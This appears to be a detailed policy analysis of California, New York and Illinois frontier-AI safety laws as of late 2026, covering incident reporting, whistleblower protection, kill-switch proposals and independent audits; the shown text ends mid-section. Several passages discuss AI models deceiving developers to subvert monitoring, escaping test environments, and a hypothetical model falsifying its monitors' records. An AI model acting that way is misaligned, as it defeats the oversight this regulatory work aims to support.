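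Developers must publish the transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified model. Every report includes the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far third-party evaluators were involved. Developers can provide all this information in a system card, which many companies already publish with new models.

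Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. But the Act does not require them to show the state the full text, whereas signatories of the EU's Code send the AI Office an unredacted framework.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

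The Act requires transparency reports only for models that a developer deploys, and it defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no report. Giving an outside evaluator access to a model does not count as deployment.

Every three months, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer can set a different reasonable schedule if it notifies the Office in writing. The summaries are confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

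California thus receives regular information about models that the public may never see, while it is uncertain how far the EU's AI Act covers such models. However, California's duty covers only the assessments a company has made. A large developer's framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 does not specify how often or how thoroughly the developer must assess these risks, so a company that examines its internal models less closely has less to report.

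### What counts as a critical safety incident

The Act lists four kinds of event, and three of them are reportable only if someone or something has already come to harm.

| Event | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or exfiltration | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| The materialisation of a catastrophic risk | Yes, the resulting harm is the incident |
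| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it |

A catastrophic risk, as the state laws define it, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

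- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the damage.

If thieves copy a model's weights but nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to California. Under the EU's Code, a signatory would have five days to report it. If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys data worth $200 million, the loss-of-control category does not apply because nobody is injured, and the damage is well below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could argue that a smaller loss still counts as harm from a catastrophic risk if a full-scale disaster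 was foreseeable, but this is not the most natural reading.

Deception is the only category that can reveal a problem before it harms anyone, but it is also the hardest to apply. It covers only deception of the developer, not of users or other companies. The exception for evaluations applies only to those designed to provoke deception, so a model that hides its actions during an ordinary programming test could still count. The developer must also judge whether the behaviour demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and experts could disagree about that.

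The 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In an emergency, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, but only if the event is already a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that thieves who had copied its model planned to use it against a hospital, the 24-hour duty would not apply, because the theft had not yet caused an injury. Other laws might still require a warning.

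### What a report contains and who can read it

The reporting form covers four points:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

The developer does not have to explain the incident's cause or describe its response, and it may amend the report if it learns more. Signatories of the EU's Code, by contrast, must provide a root-cause analysis and regular updates.

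The Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a frontier developer and may review those from members of the public. The Office and the Attorney General may pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, security and public safety. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

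From 1 January 2027, the Office must report annually to the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Act requires no public count of reports before then. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few dangerous events occurred or that many occurred but few met the Act's definition of an incident.

### Federal rules as a substitute

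SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules. This addresses companies' frequent objection that they may have to report the same event to several governments in different ways. The federal standards for reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and the designated document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

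A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the Office. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the California Act. California could thus enforce federal guidance that is voluntary under federal law, but it might no longer receive the reports itself. In September 2026, Newsom's office complained in *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. At that time, there was no federal statute to designate.

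The Act also gives way to federal law that preempts it and to any federal contract whose terms strictly conflict with it.

### Protection for employees

The Act does not let the state inspect a developer's systems, so employees are one of the few sources that could contradict the company's account. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting concerns, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

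Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the concerns with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a concern with an officer or director whom the concern is about.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that protected activity contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

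The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer with no responsibility for safety. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer if they report a violation of the Act. But a practice can be dangerous without breaking any law, and SB 53 protects only covered employees when they raise such dangers. The whistleblower chapter uses a slightly broader definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers smaller models and theft of weights that leads to property damage.

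### The case for a light law

SB 53 was a compromise after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he feared "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". The expert group he then convened likewise wanted rules "commensurate with the associated risk" and "not so burdensome as to curb innovation", according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

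The bill became less demanding as it went through the Legislature. A July 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly describes a version that would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. According to a September analysis for the California Assembly (2025), late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed the reportable incidents towards actual harm and made the summaries of internal-use risk confidential. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called the result a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

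Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed, but that a law that produces evidence about the risks makes the next law better. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and checks their claims afterwards. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another the Office of Emergency Services.

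Singer and colleagues' argument depends on the state receiving the evidence and being able to check it. SB 53 produces public frameworks and transparency reports that anyone can compare. It is much weaker on incidents, since the developer of a model that escapes without hurting anyone usually doesn't have to report the escape. Singer and colleagues conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and must build up its capacity for evaluation.

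### The Institute for Law & AI's amendments

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, makes three criticisms of the present rules and proposes specific changes in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*.

LawAI's main complaint is that the thresholds for reporting incidents are too high or too uncertain. A foreign state could steal a model's weights, or an agent could escape its test environment and attack another company, without triggering a report. LawAI also says the reports contain too little information, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. Finally, LawAI objects that the Office cannot send a report to other developers to warn them of a weakness they share, that its authority to share reports with other states is doubtful, and that the Act does not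 authorise it to share the internal-use summaries.

LawAI ranks its proposed amendments by priority:

1. Make certain events reportable even if they cause no harm. The list would include theft of unreleased weights, or any other unauthorised access or change to them. It would also include a model getting around the controls its developer has set, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it. Deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage within the catastrophic-risk categories would also count, without the minimum of 50 people or $1 billion. Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.
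2. Let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation.
3. Apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.
4. Add near misses and any other incident that the developer itself considers material to public safety, public health or national security.
5. Let the Office compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts, and direct a developer to investigate particular questions. Developers would keep evidence of an incident for five years.
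6. Replace the internal-use summaries with quarterly risk reports, and require an update within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeds the level last reported.
7. Let the Office share reports with federal and state agencies under confidentiality protections, alert exposed developers in confidence, and publish anonymised findings promptly.

The first proposal would do the most to fix the definition while keeping the law's burden fairly light. A company usually knows whether someone took its weights or its model attacked another computer, and it can report this without predicting a catastrophe. But the proposal could produce too many reports, because models often circumvent controls during tests that invite them to. Lawmakers would need to exempt such tests or limit which controls count to keep routine red-teaming results from obscuring the serious reports. The Frontier Model Forum has the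 same worry about reporting near misses.

LawAI's third proposal matters because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. SB 53 already requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of frontier models and developers. But the Legislature would have to adopt the changes, and the annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

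The power to investigate would be the biggest change to SB 53's current design. State officials would no longer have to accept a company's short description of an incident, but they would need staff who can examine the company's systems.

### Executive Order N-9-26

More incidents came to light after the July attack on Hugging Face. On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which brought forward work under two new laws on independent verifiers and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. It also directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. They had to consider whether four changes were technically feasible and likely to work:

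- requiring large frontier developers to host independent verification organisations on site for periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- expanding the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including recently reported ones.

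Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included external audits and a shutdown requirement. His order did not enact either measure, and only the Legislature can change the definition in SB 53.

### The November recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, and Newsom released it on 18 November. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford and the former White House official Jason Goldman advised on it.

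The report accepts much of the criticism of how SB 53 handles incidents. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary that supports the plan, that developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Two days should be enough to complete the four points on the current form. If the state also wants an analysis of causes, it will probably need to set a later deadline for it, as the EU's Code does.

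The report also proposes ongoing assessments by licensed verification organisations, which would give the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state would consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting developers choose their own.

Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

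Two proposals go beyond the four questions in the executive order. Under the first, the state would set minimum safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to each company. Under the second, the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin explains that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and that the state could limit this share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

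It is not entirely clear which companies the standards would bind. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to all AI companies, while UA.News and Wiblin describe rules for the major developers.

### From recommendations to a bill

None of these proposals was law by the end of November 2026. On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December.

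Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned the standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap on recursive self-improvement.

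The choice of procedure will affect how soon any new duties apply. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect on the day the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but the bill would need nearly all their votes, which could weaken it. Newsom floated a special session in September. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority, but takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin expects any court challenge would most likely rest on free speech, on California's power to regulate beyond its borders, or on due process for companies that receive a shutdown order.

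## New York's RAISE Act and its supervising office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident and requires much the same safety frameworks and transparency reports. It adds a shorter deadline for incident reports, a compulsory register of large developers, and a supervising office that can make rules. That office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

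### From the June bill to the March amendment

The legislature passed a rather different bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it in the new year through what New York calls a chapter amendment. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The text, which the New York State Senate publishes as bill S. 8828, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one.

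The law firm Alston & Bird described which companies and models the earlier version of the RAISE Act covered, and JD Supra published an account of the incident reports that version required. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the penalties.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All frontier developers, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
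| Models | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus models distilled from these for more than $5 million | Over $10^{26}$ operations |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Reportable events | Critical harm, or events that increased the risk of it | The same four events as in California |
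| Who receives reports | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | DIGIT |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment also dropped a test that developers would have had to apply before releasing a model. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the earlier version required companies to publish a safety protocol detailing how they tested for an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The tests had to consider misuse, evasion of human control, and use of the model to create another frontier model. Under the final Act, each large developer defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and must follow its published framework. A court can therefore consider whether the developer followed that framework, but it no longer has a separate "unreasonable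 risk" standard for judging the developer's tests.

The narrower definition of an incident matters at least as much. The earlier definition covered unauthorised access to model weights, failures of control and autonomous behaviour by a model. A company whose weights were stolen would have had 72 hours to tell the state if the theft increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final Act, the company has to report the theft only after it leads to death or bodily injury.

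The amendment broadened the law in some respects. It lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe, and it requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. However, only large frontier developers face penalties under the Act, so New York cannot use it to fine a smaller company for concealing an incident. California's law has the same limit.

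### The register of large developers

Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company also lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more.

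Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model's ownership changes. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and those companies share DIGIT's running costs.

The Act doesn't require companies to list their models in the statement. DIGIT could ask for such a list, because the Act lets it decide what further information the statement must contain.

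After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the duty. The state may also take enforcement action against unregistered companies, but a spokesperson would not explain how, The Paypers reported.

### What DIGIT can do

Every three months, large developers send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They can follow another reasonable schedule only if DIGIT agrees, whereas under California's SB 53 they need only notify the state. DIGIT may share both the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. SB 53 gives California no such authority over the summaries it receives.

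Like California, New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own. But a developer that chooses this route must send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities, so New York would still learn of incidents that California might not hear about.

The power to make rules is the largest difference between the two states' authorities. DIGIT can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act mentions information after a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information, and sending safety frameworks to the office. DIGIT could thus require a company to explain an incident's cause weeks after the first report, without an amendment to the Act.

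It is less certain whether DIGIT could also require reports of near misses. Such reports might count as information that serves safety and transparency, but a developer could argue that the legislature deliberately limited incident reports to four kinds of event and that DIGIT cannot add to the list by regulation.

The law firm Jones Walker notes that the Department of Financial Services has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, and contrasts it with the emergency agency California chose. But the RAISE Act does not expressly give DIGIT the power to enter a developer's offices, test its models or compel documents. The first contact named in the disclosure statement is responsible for receiving DIGIT's questions, but the Act sets no deadline for answering them.

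### Preparations for January 2027

DIGIT made its first full-time hire about three months before the law was due to take effect. Hochul appointed Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act on 21 September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Cybersecurity and AI specialists elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, and Hochul promised more recruits in the following months. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that Gilman was previously general counsel at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company, and that the state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and staff.

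Hochul was already considering further requirements, including a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

In November, the state opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January. Legal 500's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act* (2026), describes the department's guidance on the summaries of internal risk. Under that guidance, companies file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. The statute itself requires only a quarterly or other agreed schedule.

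Attorney General Letitia James is responsible for enforcing the RAISE Act in court. On 17 November she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that the unit will lead enforcement of the act, develop policy proposals and lend technical expertise to other investigations. The unit was still recruiting lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

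In September, Attorney General James invited AI workers to submit confidential complaints about dangerous or illegal conduct through a secure portal, so she does not have to rely on what companies report. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* notes that she can already act under New York's data security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. But the RAISE Act has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so an employee who loses their job after telling the state about a danger would have to look for protection in other laws.

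### The evaluation centre at Binghamton

New York is also paying for its own technical expertise. In January 2026, the state university system announced the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University (SUNY, 2026). Donors led by Binghamton graduate Tom Secunda gave $30 million, and the state added $25 million.

Hochul launched the centre's testing programme on 10 November. It brings together about 80 experts from across the state, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). The interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University. The researchers will use computers belonging to Empire AI, a consortium with roughly $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment.

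The centre will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, which could give the office a second opinion on whether a company's tests support its claims. But the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes. The RAISE Act does not give them access to unreleased models. They could, for example, test whether a public model gives dangerous answers, but they would need the developer's cooperation to check its account of an internal version.

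### An incident discovered at noon on a Monday

Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, a large frontier developer discovers that a model it uses internally has been falsifying the records its monitors rely on. No one set up a test to provoke this, and the company concludes at once that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company must report to both New York and California, assuming California has not changed SB 53 by then.

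| Question | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| When is the report due? | Noon on Thursday 4 March | Tuesday 16 March |
| Who receives it? | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services |
| What if death or serious injury is imminent? | Warn an appropriate authority by noon on Tuesday 2 March | The same |
| What must the recipient do? | Review the report and consider sending it to the Attorney General | Review the report |
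| Who else may see it? | Other government bodies, at DIGIT's discretion | The Governor, Legislature, federal government and appropriate state agencies |
| Can the recipient demand more? | Only if a DIGIT rule or another law provides for it | SB 53 gives it no such power |
| What is the maximum penalty for reporting late? | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | $1 million |

An urgent warning to the police does not replace the report to DIGIT. The company would still have to file that by Thursday.

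The company may be less sure on Monday than this example assumes. New York's deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. If Monday's records would persuade a reasonable person, the company cannot gain time by waiting for a committee to confirm the incident on Wednesday. Under SB 53, the 15 days run from discovery, and the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee confirmed it. California's deadline would then move to Thursday 18 March.

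DIGIT could send the report to California on the day it arrived, because the RAISE Act lets it share reports with "other governmental entities". California's officials would learn of the deception up to twelve days before California's reporting deadline. LawAI doubts that California has the authority to share its reports with other states.

Neither New York's law nor California's would let the recipient of a report order the company to stop using the model. The report could also be very short, because New York's form covers the same four points as California's. Officials could learn that a model had deceived its developer without learning how.

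### The cost of separate state laws

Critics object that a company operating nationwide could face different rules in every state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for one national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones". The legal summary on Mondaq describes New York's law as another unique state standard, citing its 72-hour deadline.

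Hochul replied that New York had joined California in creating a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in Schwartz, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in the city, called the alignment a positive step towards reducing "patchwork policy". Crowell & Moring describe the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard for incident reporting.

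The reply is fairly persuasive for the most difficult work. A company can write one safety framework and one transparency report for both California and New York, and it need decide only once whether an event is a critical safety incident. It can meet both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. New York's registration and fees are extra, but they are small for companies of this size. If DIGIT cost $10.4 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1.3 million, or 0.26% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Illinois's mandatory audits are a larger addition.

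New York's and California's rules may not stay aligned. If California adopts its November recommendations, New York will have the longer deadline and the narrower definition of an incident. DIGIT's rules could also create differences, and companies would have to decide separately for each state whether an event was reportable.

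## Independent audits in Illinois and California

California and New York rely largely on what frontier developers report about themselves. Their attorneys general can seek a penalty for a false report, but they may not learn that it is false unless an employee speaks up or something goes visibly wrong.

An independent audit gives an outsider access to the company's records every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to have one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this change as a move from transparency to verification. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI companies and how, but neither requires companies to hire an auditor.

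Audits can uncover things about software that users would struggle to see. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a flight-booking program that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president said that this preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the system.

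### Who needs an audit in Illinois, and when

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported it. Most of the Act follows California's and New York's laws, including their definitions of a large frontier developer and a critical safety incident. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Large developers must also register every year, and safety employees have protections similar to those in California. These duties start on 1 January 2027.

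The duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts a year later, on 1 January 2028, as does the audit requirement. Only large frontier developers need an audit. A company that qualifies after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. For example, if a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and must retain an auditor from 1 April.

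The Act does not say when the auditor must finish. The framework duty starts on the same day, so an audit in January 2028 would have almost no conduct to examine. The first informative reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### The auditor's independence and access

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the Act does not identify.

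Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. It is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count as a financial interest. If it does not, a firm could advise a developer on its safety framework and then audit the developer's compliance with it.

Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. These rules reduce the risk that sensitive information is stolen, but they make it harder for an auditor to compare documents or defend a disputed finding months later. The Act does not mention staff interviews or tests of the model,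 so an auditor who wanted either might have to argue that it counted as necessary material.

### What "substantial compliance" covers

The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. That section covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The developer must follow its framework as well as publish it, so the auditor has to examine what the developer did.

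The Illinois audit does not have to cover Section 15 of the Act, which contains the duty to report critical safety incidents, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. The auditor therefore does not have to certify that the company reported every incident to the state. An auditor would still have some reason to look at incidents, because each framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

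The Act does not define substantial compliance either. A company would probably pass if it published one transparency report a day late, but probably not if it released a major model without the tests it had promised in its framework. Auditors will have to decide the cases in between, and two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same conduct. The requirement to describe every material deviation and the reasons for it at least helps readers judge for themselves.

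The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It lists the people who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer can redact the report on much the same grounds as in California, such as trade secrets and security, and must likewise describe what it removed and why.

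Even if officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. The audited company therefore decides, at least at first, which criticisms of it the state can read. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit. Under California's November recommendations, the state would instead receive the unredacted findings.

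### Penalties in Illinois

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. The National Law Review lists failure to obtain an audit as a violation, along with missing reports, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework.

An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but if an auditor finds that a company ignored its framework, the Attorney General could use the finding as evidence of a breach that does carry a penalty. Because the developer pays for an audit that could later help the state sue it, it has a reason to prefer a less thorough auditor. The Act contains no penalty for the auditor.

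Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead of its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that, unlike in California and New York, the federal standard must require independent audits. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit does not expressly do.

### California's SB 813: choosing qualified organisations

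California's legislature dropped mandatory audits from SB 53, and no other bill requiring independent audits of AI had become law in the state by July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state has instead started by deciding who is qualified to conduct such audits.

The first law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), allows the Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI model's risks and choosing how to measure them. An applicant must show its qualifications and explain the benchmarks and methods it plans to use.

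The agency must write the criteria for designation, considering whether an organisation employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The organisation can accept payment from that company at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Designated organisations report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

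SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, though earlier drafts gave them a strong incentive to do so. One draft would have let a developer sued for injury use certification of its model as a defence, and a later one would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Companies therefore gain less from an audit than they would have under the earlier drafts, but a mistaken audit also does less harm to an injured person's case.

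### California's AB 1405: rules for auditors

The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applies to auditors who check the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Such auditors must eventually register with the Government Operations Agency and follow rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment.
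- They may not audit their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the company.
- They may not assign someone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor could begin negotiating for a job there within days of finishing a favourable report.

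The auditor's report must explain the results and the evidence for them and, where appropriate, suggest ways to fix any deficiency. It must also describe what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in access, which would show readers when a developer had limited what the auditor could see. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require either to publish it or send it to the state.

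Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not punish employees for making such reports. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and the contents of audit reports by following their profession's standards. The state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

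### The timetable

The Governor of California's Executive Order N-9-26 gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application requirements under SB 813, eight months before the statutory deadline. The agency has until 1 December 2027, instead of 1 January 2029, to open the register of auditors.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | California's criteria for verification organisations are due |
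| 1 December 2027 | California's register of AI auditors is due to open |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin |
| 1 January 2029 | California's ban on unregistered auditors begins |

The order does not change the date of the ban. An auditor can stay off the register and avoid its rules for the first 13 months, although a developer that wants a credible report might insist on a registered firm.

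California's rules may not apply to the audits that Illinois requires. AB 1405 covers audits of compliance with "state law" and requires auditors to list the *California* laws they work under. This suggests that it doesn't cover an audit under Illinois law alone. A developer might commission one audit for both states, since their framework requirements are nearly identical. California's rules would then apply to the part that concerns SB 53.

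### Documents, conduct and safety

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model's ability to help build biological weapons, and to add safeguards before release if that ability exceeds a certain threshold. An auditor could check this promise in three ways.

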